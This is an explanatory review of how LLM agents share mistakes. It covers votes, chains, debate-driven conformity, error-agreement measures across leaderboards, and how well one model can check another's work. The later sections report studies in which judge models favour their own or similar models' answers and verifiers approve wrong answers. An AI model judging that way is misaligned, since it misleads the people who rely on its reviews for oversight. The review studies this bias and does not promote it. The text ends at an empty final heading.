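At a correlation of 0.5, thirty agents provide slightly less information than two independent ones. Three agents would provide more information than those thirty if their correlation were 0.1.

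The formula doesn't show how often a vote will fail, because different patterns of error can produce the same average correlation. Suppose a model never errs on five-sixths of the questions and errs 60% of the time on the rest, for an overall error rate of 10%. Three copies have a correlation of 0.56 and an effective number of 1.4, which suggests that they are slightly better than one. But on the hard questions, the majority is wrong 65% of the time, so the vote's overall error rate is 10.8%. Voting makes this system worse because it amplifies whichever answer the model gives more often, and on the hard questions that answer is wrong.

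In this example, the copies sample their answers independently on any given question, but their failures are still correlated across questions because the same sixth of the questions is hard for all of them.

### Why a chain is different

A system that uses a vote or a review can succeed even if one agent fails, but a chain succeeds only if every step does. If five steps each succeed 90% of the time and fail independently, the chain succeeds 59% of the time (0.9⁵). If all five fail on exactly the same reports, it succeeds 90% of the time.

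Each step spoils ten out of 100 reports. If the failures are independent, they fall mostly on different reports and together spoil about 41. If they are fully shared, every step spoils the same ten reports, so the total is only ten.

The table compares failure rates when each agent is wrong 10% of the time. In the first row, the system fails only if the answerer makes an error and the reviewer misses it.

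| Arrangement | Independent failures | Half shared | All shared |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answerer and reviewer | 1.0% | 5.3% | 10% |
| Majority of three | 2.8% | 5.8% | 10% |
| Chain of five | 41% | 28% | 10% |

Pan and colleagues report in a review of recent experiments that agents on the same model often fail together, so engineers can't calculate a system's reliability by multiplying its parts' probabilities of success or failure. Doing so underestimates the reliability of a chain and overestimates that of a system of checks.

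Making failures overlap isn't a good enough reason to put one model at every step. The model may plan badly on some reports and misread filings on others, so the overlap may be small. The weakest step usually matters more, because a chain can't succeed more often than its weakest step does. Suppose the planner succeeds 70% of the time and the other four agents 95%. If failures are independent, the chain succeeds 57% of the time, and even perfect overlap would only raise that to 70%. With independent failures, improving the planner to 90% raises the chain's success rate from 57% to 73%, while making one of the other agents perfect raises it only to 60%.

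Likewise, a second provider protects a pipeline from outages only if it can take over when the first fails. Suppose two providers are each available 99.5% of the time and their outages are unrelated. A pipeline that needs both is available only 99.0% of the time, so it has about twice the downtime of a pipeline that uses one. If either provider can do the whole job when the other fails, the pipeline is unavailable only 0.0025% of the time.

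Most pipelines mix the two arrangements. In the financial example, the planner and the combiner are links in a chain, and the report fails if either does badly. The two answerers and the reviewer are supposed to catch one another's mistakes. The firm should therefore look for the strongest planner and combiner, and worry about shared errors mainly among the answerers and the reviewer.

### Teams of up to thirty agents

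In *The Ringelmann Effect in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (June 2026), Bertalanič and Fortuna measured how quickly extra agents stop contributing anything new. They named the problem after Maximilien Ringelmann, whose rope-pulling experiments, published in 1913, showed that output per person falls as a team grows.

They ran teams of up to 30 copies of Qwen2.5-7B, a small model, on three tests:

- MMLU-Hard has 724 multiple-choice questions in subjects such as physics and accounting.
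- GSM-Hard has 1,017 arithmetic word problems, and any number is a possible answer.
- GPQA Diamond has 198 multiple-choice science questions at graduate level.

Each agent first answered alone, then revised its answer twice, each time after reading its teammates' answers. The team's answer was the most common final answer. The mixed teams had equal numbers of Qwen, Llama and Ministral models, all of similar size, and answered about 200 questions from each test.

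The effective team size in this study measures how varied the answers are. For thirty agents, it is 1 if they all agree, about 1.16 if they split 29 to 1, and 2 if they split evenly between two answers. The researchers calculated it for teams of different sizes, then fitted a curve in which the correlation is *cN*^(−β) for a team of *N* agents. If β is 0, the correlation stays the same as the team grows, and the effective size cannot exceed 1/*c*. For debating teams, β was at or near 0 on all three tests.

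| Test | Ceiling, one model | Ceiling, three families | Measured with 30 agents, one model | Measured with 30 agents, three families |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Hard | 1.18 | 1.86 | 1.12 | 1.34 |
| GSM-Hard | 1.74 | 2.85 | 1.79 | 2.25 |
| GPQA | 1.24 | 1.80 | 1.15 | 1.27 |

The fitted ceilings suggest that mixing models raises the limit by 45% to 64%, but actual teams of thirty agents gained only 10% to 26%. The measured gains are the safer guide to what mixing achieved, because the fitted curve for the mixed MMLU-Hard team gives an effective size of about 1.80 at thirty agents, while the measured size was 1.34.

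The comparison also favours mixing because the one-model figures are for Qwen, whose copies agreed with one another more than those of the other two families did. On GPQA, Llama alone had a ceiling of about 1.82, as high as the mixed team's. On MMLU-Hard, Llama and Ministral alone had ceilings between 1.4 and 1.6, so mixing still raised the ceiling, but by less than it did compared with Qwen alone.

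The effective sizes also measure how much the answers vary, rather than how many independent chances the team has of being right. Agents that give different wrong answers add variety without bringing the team closer to the right one. For thirty debating copies of Qwen on GSM-Hard, the ceiling on effective size was 1.74 when measured by variety of answers but only 1.14 when measured by correctness.

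Copies of larger models agreed even more. For the 32-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5, the ceilings were 1.04 on MMLU-Hard, 1.30 on GSM-Hard and 1.03 on GPQA. Five copies of Qwen3-8B, a reasoning model, had an effective size of 1.02 on MMLU-Hard. This figure overstates the problem, because the model answered 87% of those questions correctly on its own, and copies that are usually right will usually agree. The risk to a pipeline depends on how often they agree on the remaining 13%.

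All the agents in these teams had the same role, and most of the models were small. Bertalanič and Fortuna expect that separate roles, tools and a dedicated checker would reduce the correlation, but they didn't test this.

### Agreement from the start and agreement from discussion

Agents can agree because they started with the same answer or because they persuaded one another. Reid and colleagues call the second process conformity bias.

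Bertalanič and Fortuna separated the two by comparing debate with a condition in which agents did not influence each other. In that condition, each agent revised its answer as many times as in debate, but it read its own earlier answer in place of a teammate's. The table gives the effective size of a team of thirty Qwen agents, measured by the variety of their answers. The pre-discussion figures come from the fitted curves.

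| Test | Before discussion | After debate | After revising alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Hard | 1.07 | 1.12 | 1.21 |
| GPQA | 1.16 | 1.15 | 1.29 |
| GSM-Hard | 4.7 | 1.79 | 6.10 |

On the two multiple-choice tests, the copies agreed almost completely before they read anything from one another, so debate had little variety to remove. On GSM-Hard, they began with quite different answers, and debate removed most of that variety.

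A simple equation from the study describes the two sources. If *r*₀ is the agreement before discussion and each round removes a share *a* of the remaining disagreement, then after *t* rounds the agreement is roughly

1 − (1 − *r*₀)(1 − *a*)ᵗ

On GSM-Hard, agreement rose from 0.51 to 0.78 over two rounds, which is equivalent to removing about a third of the remaining disagreement each round. Limiting the discussion reduces *a* or *t*, but in this model it can't lower agreement below *r*₀. Lowering *r*₀ requires agents that start with different answers, which is the argument for mixing models. Their answers will differ less if the models make many of the same mistakes.

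The number of teammates an agent reads affects agreement about as much as the number of debate rounds. In tests, agents that read two teammates for four rounds reached nearly the same level of agreement as agents that read four for two rounds. Shortening a debate but letting each agent read more teammates may therefore barely change how much the agents agree.

Agents' correctness can be correlated simply because some questions are harder than others, so Bertalanič and Fortuna also adjusted for how many agents had answered each question correctly in the first round. On MMLU-Hard, the remaining correlation was 0.74 after debate, 0.33 after agents revised alone, and 0.04 when they instead read answers to unrelated questions. The copies' initial agreement hides much of the effect of discussion, which kept them on a shared answer that some would otherwise have abandoned.

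Conformity did little harm to accuracy. The teams got 57.9% right on MMLU-Hard after debate and 58.7% after revising alone, compared with 26.4% and 28.2% on GSM-Hard, and 31.8% and 31.3% on GPQA. Chance could explain all three differences. On GSM-Hard, both kinds of revision raised accuracy from about 10%, so the gain came from trying again, not from reading other agents' work.

Debate reduced the disagreement that can warn of an error. On GSM-Hard, all thirty agents gave the same wrong answer to 26% of the questions after debate, but to 3% after revising alone. On GPQA, the figures were 48% and 35%. A firm that sends disputed figures to an analyst would have sent far fewer of these errors after a debate, even though the final answers were about equally accurate. It could avoid this by recording each agent's answer before the agents see one another's work, and using those answers to decide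 what a person should check.

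## How far do different models share their mistakes?

A second model can catch a mistake only if it doesn't make the same one. In the teams that Bertalanič and Fortuna tested, mixing three families of small models added less variety than the fitted curves predicted. Comparisons of hundreds of models show that models from different companies give the same wrong answer much more often than they would by guessing at random. Researchers disagree about how much of this overlap comes from the models and how much from the questions.

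### Why raw agreement misleads

Counting the questions on which two models are both right or both wrong makes accurate models look alike even if their mistakes are unrelated. Two such models that each get 90% right will both be right on 81% of questions (0.9 × 0.9) and both wrong on 1% (0.1 × 0.1), a total of 82%. If each gets 50% right, the total is only 50%.

Error consistency, a measure that vision researchers proposed in 2020 to compare image classifiers with people, removes the agreement that chance would produce:

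error consistency = (observed − expected) / (1 − expected)

Error consistency is 0 if two models agree no more often than unrelated models of the same accuracy would, and 1 if they succeed and fail on exactly the same questions. Suppose two models with 90% accuracy agree on 90% of questions. Unrelated models would agree on 82%, so the error consistency is (0.90 − 0.82)/(1 − 0.82), or about 0.44. Out of 100 questions, both models are right on 85, both are wrong on five, and only one is right on the other ten. Half of each model's mistakes are therefore on questions the other model also gets wrong, compared with a tenth if they were unrelated.

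Two models with 50% accuracy and the same 90% agreement would have an error consistency of 0.80. When two models are equally accurate, their error consistency equals the correlation *r* in the formula for the effective number of agents, so the pair with an error consistency of 0.44 is equivalent to about 1.4 independent agents.

### What CAPA adds

Error consistency records only whether each model was right. If two answerers report different wrong figures for a debt, it counts them as agreeing, although the mismatch would alert the reviewer. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) proposed a measure called chance adjusted probabilistic agreement (CAPA), which counts different wrong answers as disagreement.

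CAPA uses the same formula as error consistency but calculates both terms differently. For multiple-choice questions, the observed agreement is the probability that the two models would pick the same option, averaged over all questions. The expected agreement is

*p*₁*p*₂ + (1 − *p*₁)(1 − *p*₂) × average of 1/(*k* − 1)

Here *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the average probabilities that the two models give to the correct option, and *k* is the number of options. The last factor is the chance that two wrong answers match if each model picks a wrong option at random. For two models with 90% accuracy and four options per question, the expected agreement is 0.81 + 0.01/3, or 0.813.

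The pair above got five questions wrong together. Error consistency is the same whether or not their wrong answers matched, but CAPA isn't:

| On the five questions both get wrong | Error consistency | CAPA |
|---|---|---|
| They always give the same wrong answer | 0.44 | 0.46 |
| They always give different wrong answers | 0.44 | 0.20 |

CAPA stays above 0 in the second row because the models still tend to fail on the same questions.

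These figures assume that each model only names an option. Where a model's probabilities are available, CAPA can account for near ties. Suppose one model gives two options probabilities of 49% and 51%, and another gives them 51% and 49%. The models name different options, but their probabilities are almost identical, and their observed agreement is 0.50. If the two models instead gave the first option 99% and 51%, they would name the same option, but one would be nearly certain and the other almost undecided, so their observed agreement would be only slightly higher, at 0.51.

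CAPA is less suited to comparing pairs of models with very different accuracies. *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents* (2026) shows mathematically that equal CAPA values can correspond to quite different underlying correlations when the models' accuracies differ.

### Error agreement across hundreds of models

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) used a simpler measure called error agreement, which is how often two models give the same wrong answer when both are wrong. The study used stored answers from two public leaderboards, one run by the company Hugging Face and Stanford's HELM.

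| | Hugging Face | HELM |
|---|---|---|
| Models | 349 | 71 |
| Questions | 12,032 | 14,042 |
| Average error agreement | 0.42 | 0.60 |
| Expected if models picked wrong options at random | 0.13 | 0.33 |
| Pairs of models above the expected value | 100% | 97.5% |

HELM's figure is higher mostly because its questions have three wrong options, whereas most of the Hugging Face questions have nine. Two models that both answer a HELM question wrongly are therefore more likely to pick the same option by chance. Corrected for chance with the formula above, the figures are 0.34 for Hugging Face and 0.40 for HELM.

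Kim and colleagues then used regression to estimate how much each feature of a pair of models adds to their error agreement when the other features stay the same. On Hugging Face, a shared developer added 6.6 percentage points and a shared architecture (the network's basic design) added 7.6. On HELM, where many models are proprietary and their architectures are often secret, a shared developer added 2.2 points.

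On HELM, predicted error agreement was 13.5 points higher when both models were one standard deviation more accurate than average, compared with 5 points higher on Hugging Face. By the HELM estimate, two strong models from different companies would share more of their wrong answers than two average models from the same company.

Company names can also be a poor guide to whether two particular models share mistakes. Google's text-unicorn and Writer's palmyra-x-v3 gave the same answer to 99.87% of the HELM questions that both got wrong. Both were wrong on about 22% of the test, or roughly 3,100 questions, and their wrong answers differed on only about four of them. Kim and colleagues knew of no public connection between the two models. For comparison, two Llama models, one of which Meta built from the other's line, gave the same answer to 97% of the questions that both got wrong. A developer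 who had picked the Google and Writer models as independent answerers would have gained almost nothing from the second.

The researchers also tested a task that wasn't multiple choice, asking 20 models to rate how well 60 CVs fitted 30 job descriptions. They defined a model's error as the difference between its rating and a human's, and these errors had a correlation of about 0.65 between models. This correlation is harder to interpret because every model's error depends on the same human rating. If the person rated a CV too harshly, all the models would seem too generous.

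### Do better models make more similar mistakes?

Using CAPA, Goel and colleagues found the same trend with accuracy. They sorted 130 models from the Hugging Face leaderboard into five bands by accuracy and compared each model with others in its band. They left out pairs from the same developer, since one model might be a modified version of the other. On both test sets, the more accurate models had higher CAPA scores, and the trend also held within individual subjects.

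If the trend continues, a developer who upgrades every agent to a stronger model will have fewer errors, but a larger share of the remaining errors will be common to all the agents. Goel and colleagues, like Kim's team, were particularly concerned about models that judge other models.

Goel and colleagues found that models were only slightly more similar on harder questions, so strong models' errors probably don't coincide just because these models miss only the hardest questions. The trend toward similar errors was stronger among models that developers had trained further to follow instructions, which suggests that this later training makes models more alike. A different architecture didn't seem to be enough to prevent similar errors.

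Faulty answer keys could also produce the trend. Suppose a test has 100 four-option questions and the key is wrong for three of them. Two models make their real mistakes independently and choose among the incorrect options at random. If each model knows 60% of the answers, their error agreement is 0.36, barely above the 0.33 expected by chance. If each knows 95%, it is 0.89. The stronger models make few real mistakes, so most of their apparent shared mistakes are correct answers to the three questions with a wrong key.

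Wrong options that are nearly right could have a similar effect, as Kim and colleagues acknowledge. A weak model may pick any wrong answer, while a strong one rules out the absurd options and, when it errs, picks the most plausible wrong one. Two strong models would then share a real mistake, but because both had learned most of the subject, not because they had the same unusual weakness.

### Faulty keys, tempting options and shared conventions

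Flawed questions account for many of the most extreme cases of agreement on a wrong answer. *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (Bradley, 2024) compared 37 models on MMLU-Pro, a test with more than 12,000 questions. On seven questions, at least 36 of the models chose the same wrong answer. In six of the seven, the answer key was wrong or more than one option was correct.

But seven questions are too few to explain the general pattern. Every pair of models in the study shared more wrong answers than chance would predict, and a typical pair had about 4,600 errors in common. On the 160 questions that all 37 models got wrong, the share of models choosing the most popular wrong answer ranged from about what chance would produce to 100%. Some wrong answers attracted more models than chance would predict, even when not every model chose them.

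Tests with pictures may have more flawed questions. *Auditing VLM Benchmarks from Existing Evaluation Runs* (2026) reports that when two of three models were both wrong about an image, they chose the same wrong option 64% to 74% of the time. Shuffling the answers so that they came from different questions lowered the rate to 26% to 27%. On 8.9% of the 1,500 questions, every usable answer was the same but differed from the answer key. A separate study with human reviewers found a similar rate of labelling errors, so some of the apparent shared mistakes are probably correct answers.

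Agreement among models doesn't prove that an answer key is wrong, because the models may have the same gap in knowledge. *Truncated Reasoning Under a Budget* (2026) describes a hand check of three suspicious science questions. For one, there was independent evidence that the key was wrong. Another was ambiguous, and the third listed the same wrong option twice. In *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (2026), experts separate the model's errors from grading software errors and defects in the question, which would be a sensible step before counting shared mistakes.

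After such checks, some shared errors remain. *LLMs as a Jury* (2026) graded four models, each from a different family, and marked all of them wrong on six of 198 graduate-level science questions. In two cases the answer was correct but in an unexpected format. The other four errors came from conventions or assumptions that the models shared. On one chemistry question, for instance, all four models gave the energy released per mole, while the key gave it per gram. Whether that counts as ignorance is debatable, but it would still be a failure in a pipeline, for example if an analyst needed earnings per share and all four models reported total earnings.

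A test's format can also make models agree. *Where Cross-Question Structure in LLM Errors Comes From* (Ali, 2026) found that, apart from overall skill, the largest pattern shared across 24 models' results was a preference for certain answer letters. When Ali rotated the options, the pattern followed the letter rather than the content. The pattern also depended heavily on one small model, Llama-3.2-1B.

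Multiple choice can hide shared failures as well, because a model that doesn't know the answer may guess it. Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, gave models the same 79 science questions with and without the options. Every question was answered correctly by at least one model when the options were given, but all the models failed on the same ten questions when they weren't. So a low rate of shared failure on a multiple-choice test is weak evidence that the rate will be low in a pipeline whose agents have to write their own answers.

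### Predicting shared failure from how models write

The leaderboard studies mostly cover models from 2024 and earlier. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (Tieman and Markou, 2026) covers 38 newer and older models, including GPT-5.6, on ten families of benchmarks. It examines whether the way two models write ordinary text predicts whether they fail together on tests.

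They collected 50 responses from each model to each of 100 open-ended prompts, then compared the responses using a file-compression program. Such programs shorten a text by exploiting patterns that recur in it. If two texts share patterns, they take up less space when compressed together than when compressed separately. If *C* is the compressed size, the distance between texts *x* and *y* is

( *C*(*x* and *y* together) − smaller of *C*(*x*) and *C*(*y*) ) / larger of *C*(*x*) and *C*(*y*)

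Suppose two responses compress to 1,000 and 1,200 bytes separately and to 1,800 bytes together. Their distance is (1,800 − 1,000)/1,200, or 0.67. The distance is near 0 for identical responses and near 1 for responses with no patterns in common.

Two texts can also compress well together just because they use the same characters in similar proportions. Tieman and Markou therefore shuffled the bytes in every response, measured the distances again, and kept only the part of the original distance that the shuffled versions didn't predict. This adjusted distance reflects how models order their text. Pairs of models with a larger raw distance had slightly more shared failure, but pairs with a larger adjusted distance had less.

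Their measure of shared failure is the fraction of questions on which both models give the same wrong answer, out of the questions that at least one model gets wrong. In the earlier example, both models were wrong on five questions and exactly one was wrong on another ten, so if their wrong answers matched on all five, their shared failure would be 5/15, or 0.33.

The expected value is the probability that both models are wrong, given that at least one is, multiplied by the probability that two wrong answers match. For two unrelated models that are each 90% accurate, the first probability is 0.01/0.19, or 0.053. Tieman and Markou estimated the second from the wrong answers that the other 36 models gave to the same questions, so the expected value is higher when almost all models choose the same wrong option. If two wrong answers normally match half the time, the expected value is 0.026, and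 the chance-corrected shared failure is (0.33 − 0.026)/(1 − 0.026), or about 0.32.

Models that wrote more differently shared fewer failures. The partial correlation between difference in writing and shared failures was −0.216 (95% interval −0.309 to −0.122), after allowing for the models' accuracy and how similar in meaning their responses were. It was negative on all ten benchmark families. The average excess agreement fell from 0.167 among the pairs that wrote most alike to 0.086 among those that wrote most differently.

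Differences in meaning predicted shared mistakes much less well. The average excess agreement was 0.141 among pairs whose responses were most similar in meaning and 0.139 among the least similar. So a developer who picked two models because they gave different opinions in conversation would have little reason to expect them to make different errors.

The relationship with writing is real but weak. A correlation of −0.216 accounts for only about 5% of the remaining variation between pairs, so a developer who used it to predict how two particular models would behave would often be wrong. The estimate also depends on how the researchers adjust for accuracy. In one check it was −0.143 when they used ranks and −0.026 when they assumed a straight-line relationship, though they argue that ranks fit the data better. The researchers also didn't build teams from models that write differently, so they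 can't say whether choosing models this way would prevent failures.

### How much agreement is too much?

All these measures compare real models with hypothetical independent ones. *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (Jo, Garg and Raghavan, 2026) argues that there is no single correct way to define how independent models would behave. One of the critics, Nikhil Garg, also co-wrote the Kim study.

Their main example is question difficulty. In the calculation of error consistency above, an independent model is equally likely to fail on every question. Suppose instead that four-fifths of the questions are so easy that both models always get them right, and that each model has a 50% chance of getting each of the rest right, independently of the other. Both models have 90% accuracy, and they agree on 90% of the questions: all the easy ones and half of the hard ones. These figures gave an error consistency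 of 0.44, even though the models' errors are independent once we know which questions are hard.

Jo and colleagues applied this idea to the data from HELM and Hugging Face. They used item response theory, a method from educational testing, in which the probability that model *j* gets question *i* right is

Φ( *aᵢθⱼ* + *dᵢ* )

Here *θⱼ* is the model's ability, *dᵢ* is how easy the question is, and *aᵢ* is how sharply it separates strong models from weak ones. The function Φ turns the result into a probability between 0 and 1. The researchers treated each answer option as a separate item, so their baseline also accounts for wrong options that most models tend to choose. They then checked whether pairs of models still deviated from its predictions in the same way.

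Much of the apparent excess agreement disappeared. Some correlations went from strongly positive to slightly negative.

This doesn't prove that the models are independent, because the difficulty of a question has to be estimated from the models' own answers. If every model in the sample fails the same questions because of a shared weakness, those questions will look hard. When Jo and colleagues included only OpenAI's models from HELM, the correlations between them fell to the level of noise. The similarity between OpenAI's models appeared as the sample grew to include other companies' models, some of which could answer the supposedly hard questions.

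The data alone can't determine which baseline to use. Jo and colleagues prove that a sufficiently flexible baseline can explain away any pattern of agreement. In the extreme case, the baseline has a separate setting for each question that determines which models will get it right, so no agreement counts as excess.

*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compares forecasts by GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions. The correlation between the models' errors averaged 0.77, whereas earlier research on human forecasters typically found 0.1 to 0.3. But the human figures come from other studies, and the choice of events affects the correlation, because an event that nobody expected makes every forecaster wrong in the same direction. A fair comparison would need people and models to forecast the same events.

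The baseline that Jo and colleagues used also can't show whether a question is hard because the evidence is ambiguous or because all the models learned the same error. Checking whether people can answer the question helps to settle that, as with the analog clocks.

### Which findings withstand the objection

The evidence that models agree "too much" on average is weak. Jo and colleagues could not tell from the HELM data whether models are nearly independent once difficulty is taken into account, or so alike that the data can't show it. The same doubt applies to the average excess agreement in Tieman and Markou's study. Their baseline accounts for tempting wrong options, but it uses each model's overall error rate and so ignores differences in question difficulty.

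Comparisons between pairs of models that answer the same questions are more reliable, because every pair faces the same difficult questions and faulty answer keys. Jo and colleagues found two clusters of models on Hugging Face even after allowing for question difficulty. Strengths in different subjects didn't explain the clusters, but the clusters did correspond to the models' origins, including their developers and families. So the finding that related models share more mistakes still holds. Tieman and Markou's contrast between pairs that write alike and pairs that don't probably holds too, although the doubt about how they allowed for accuracy remains.

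Among recent leading models, switching to another company's model seems to reduce shared mistakes only slightly. Chen tested 15 models, including Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, and found an average error correlation of 0.53 within a family and 0.46 between families on a mix of fairly easy questions. On harder questions, the figures were 0.40 and 0.38.

Switching from copies of one model to different models made a larger difference. Chen found a correlation of 0.80 between repeated answers from the best model and 0.42 between different models of similar accuracy. By the earlier formula, three copies of the best model would be equivalent to about 1.2 independent agents, and three different models to about 1.6. Question difficulty raises both correlations, so it is unlikely to explain a gap this large.

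The evidence that better models make more similar mistakes is less secure. Two studies using different measures found this trend, and Goel and colleagues found that difficulty had little effect on it. But faulty answer keys and nearly correct options affect the results of accurate models more, and Jo and colleagues did not test whether the trend remains after accounting for their baseline. The trend would be more convincing if it appeared on questions whose answer keys experts had checked.

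A firm choosing a second model can avoid much of this dispute. It needs to know how often both models will report the same wrong figure, and it can count such matches in its own records without deciding how often independent models would have matched. Suppose its current model gets ten figures in a hundred wrong. Model B also gets ten wrong, five of them with the same wrong figure as the current model. Model C gets 14 wrong, but only three match. If the firm sends every disagreement to an analyst, five errors would get through with B and only three with C. However, the analyst would have to check 18 disagreements with C instead of ten with B, assuming the paired models never give different wrong figures for the same item.

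With three or more models, the firm also has to count how often they all fail together, because pairwise figures aren't enough to determine it, as Chen proves. Suppose three models answer four questions and each gets two wrong. If the first misses questions 1 and 2, the second 1 and 3, and the third 1 and 4, every pair shares one failure, and all three fail on question 1. If the third misses 2 and 3 instead, every pair still shares one failure, but no question is missed by all three.

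## Can a model catch the mistakes of a model like itself?

Models often catch their own slips, especially in a new conversation, but they tend to approve mistakes they would have made themselves. A reviewer that can run a program or look up a figure depends less on what its model learned in training, so it can find errors it would otherwise miss.

### How a shared mistake passes review

A judge with an answer key can grade work it couldn't have done itself. Without a key, it has to compare the work with the answer it would have given, so a mistake it would also have made looks correct, and a right answer it would have missed looks wrong.

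Suppose an answerer and a judge, working separately, would each get 90 of 100 figures right. Both are right on 85, only one is right on ten, and both are wrong on five, including four where they give the same wrong figure. If the judge approves only figures that match its own, it will approve 89, including the four shared mistakes. It will catch six of the answerer's ten errors and reject five correct figures.

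The judge would estimate the answerer's accuracy at 89%, very close to the true 90%, because its two kinds of error nearly cancel out:

estimated accuracy − true accuracy = shared wrong answers − right answers the judge would miss

Kim and colleagues measured this effect using stored leaderboard answers. They used the most accurate model from each company as a judge and marked all the other models against its answers. Each judge overrated models weaker than itself, especially those from its own company, and underrated stronger ones. The formula explains why, since a weak model gives few right answers that the judge would miss, and the mistakes they share outnumber them. But no judge in this experiment read the answers being marked, so the results show only what happens when judging consists of comparing answers with the judge's own. A real judge might also find a flaw by following the steps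 of a solution.

Goel and colleagues had nine judge models mark 39 models' written answers to 8,707 questions as right or wrong, without an answer key. They also gave the models the same questions in multiple-choice form to measure each model's accuracy and its similarity to each judge. Judges tended to give higher scores to models more similar to themselves, with an average correlation of 0.84 between score and similarity.

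Much of that correlation could reflect accuracy, since a good model gives many of the same right answers as a good judge. Controlling for accuracy reduced the correlation to between 0.35 and 0.65, depending on the judge, but it remained statistically significant for all nine judges. For example, Qwen2.5-72B marked 71% of answers from its smaller relative Qwen2.5-7B as correct and 67% of those from Llama-3.1-70B, although Llama had scored higher on the multiple-choice version, 51% to 41%.

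### Do newer judges still favour their own work?

Goel's judges all date from 2024. Tests on 2026 models give mixed results.

*The Judge Is Not Impartial* (Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5, on 620 questions from practising doctors. Every model answered every question, then ranked all eight unlabelled answers. To separate bias from quality, the researchers compared the rank each model gave its own answer with the average rank the other seven gave it.

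All eight judges ranked their own answers higher than the other judges did, by 1.22 places on average. The gap ranged from 0.32 places for Qwen3.8-27B to 2.94 for GPT-5.6 Sol. Claude Opus 5's gap was only 0.97, but it could hardly have been larger, because the other judges ranked its answers second on average and it ranked them first nearly every time.

Removing the scoring criteria barely changed the result. Naming the author of each answer reduced the bias by only about 8%, so hiding names is a weak safeguard. The judges may have been responding to a familiar style or way of reasoning. The study can't show whether a judge or the other seven were closer to the truth, because doctors had not finished reviewing the answers.

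In *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026) had ten models, including Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, each choose 20 story elements from a list of 200, then score their own and one another's choices. The researchers had written every element, so the judges couldn't recognize a model by its writing style. Seven of the ten judges gave their own choices higher average scores. This preference disappeared once the researchers controlled for the quality of the choices and the strictness of the judges, and excluded two judges that gave nearly everything the same score.

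The same choices scored about 0.4 points higher on a seven-point scale when the prompt called them "your own selection" than when it attributed them to "another language model", regardless of their actual source. Ansari's team found no such increase, possibly because it used product names as labels and a model may be unable to identify its own.

Other recent work also suggests that the bias varies. *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges* (2026) reports that eight of 20 models favoured their own work, nine marked it down and three did neither to a measurable degree. *CAREBench* (2026), a benchmark of risks to children, found no strong sign that judges were lenient towards their own families. A developer can't assume that a particular judge is or isn't biased.

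### Accepting wrong answers

A judge's preferences matter less to a pipeline than how often it approves errors. In *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025) studied this with 37 open models on nine sets of questions with known answers. They considered a system that keeps asking one model for answers until a second model, the verifier, accepts one. After enough tries, the system's accuracy equals the share of accepted answers that are correct. They call the improvement over the first model's own accuracy the verifier gain.

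Suppose a model answers 70 of 100 questions correctly, and a verifier accepts 63 of the correct answers. If it also accepts seven of the 30 wrong answers, 63 of the 70 accepted answers are correct, so accuracy among accepted answers is 90%, a gain of 20 points. If it accepts 21 of the wrong answers, accuracy rises only to 75%.

Checking answers helped least when a model checked its own, more when it checked those of another model in the same family, and most when it checked those of a model from a different family. A model accepted another model's wrong answers more often when the two models' solutions were more similar. Models that were better at solving problems were also more likely to accept their own wrong answers.

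A strong model that checks itself has few errors to remove, so some of the difference in gain is unavoidable. The rate at which a verifier accepts wrong answers is better evidence, because it doesn't depend on how many wrong answers there are. However, a strong model's mistakes may be harder for any verifier to spot.

Strong models may also gain little from self-review because they have already checked their work while answering. Phrases such as "let me check" appeared in 96% of answers from the Qwen3 family, but only 1% to 2% of answers from two older families. Such checking may explain why, in the code-review experiment described earlier, GPT-5.5 gained from reviewing its own programs and Claude Opus 4.7 did not. Xiang and colleagues suggest that Claude had already caught most of the errors it could find by reading.

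### Reviewing one's own work

A model that misses its own error may lack the knowledge to see it, or may have the knowledge and not use it. *Self-Correction Bench* (Tsui, 2025) separated these possibilities by planting the same error either in a user's message or in the model's own reply, which the model then continued. If the model corrects the error only in the user's message, it must have had the knowledge.

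Fourteen open models without reasoning training were, on average, 64.5% less likely to recover from an error in their own reply than from the same error in a user's message. At that rate, a model that recovers from 80% of the errors in a user's message would recover from about 28% of the same errors in its own reply. Adding the word "Wait" after the error reduced this "blind spot" by 89%. Models trained to reason at length had little or no blind spot, probably because their training examples contain many corrections, which are rare in ordinary training examples.

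These errors were planted. When Tsui took errors that models had made themselves and presented them as someone else's, the models caught only 4.3% to 10.8% of them. The models might have caught more if told to look for mistakes, but the result suggests that many natural errors come from gaps in knowledge, which a new prompt can't fill.

A new conversation can still help a model apply what it knows when it checks its own work. In *Self-Attribution Bias*, Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026) had models write software repairs and rate whether they were correct. In a new conversation, the models rated a working repair above a faulty one in about 99% of pairs. This fell to 92% when they rated the repair in the same conversation they had written it in, and to 89% when they rated it in the same reply. Ratings rose most for faulty repairs, and allowing more reasoning didn't reliably help. Telling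 a model that it had written the code wasn't enough to cause the bias, unlike the labels in Chae's experiment. This may be because judging code that fails its tests leaves less room for taste than choosing story elements.

*Cross-Context Review* (Song, 2026) found a smaller benefit on 30 programs, tutorials and talks with 150 planted errors. Claude Opus 4.6 did better when it reviewed the work in a new conversation than when it reviewed it a second time in the original one, where the second review mostly added false alarms. But reviewing in a new conversation was not significantly better than reviewing once in the original. Song first reported a significant difference, then withdrew the claim after excluding a run with unreliable records.

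Some models are much better than others at reviewing their own work. *Articulate but Wrong* (2026) examined 262 cases in which models updated old code and accidentally changed what it did. When asked whether the new code behaved the same as the old, the models wrongly said yes in 31.7% of these cases. Five models missed almost none of their own errors, while five others missed between 20% and 100%. The model that made the most errors missed none of them, and another that made fewer missed all of its own. A low miss rate doesn't prove that a model is a good reviewer, because a model that rejects everything also misses nothing.

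### One model as builder, defender and breaker

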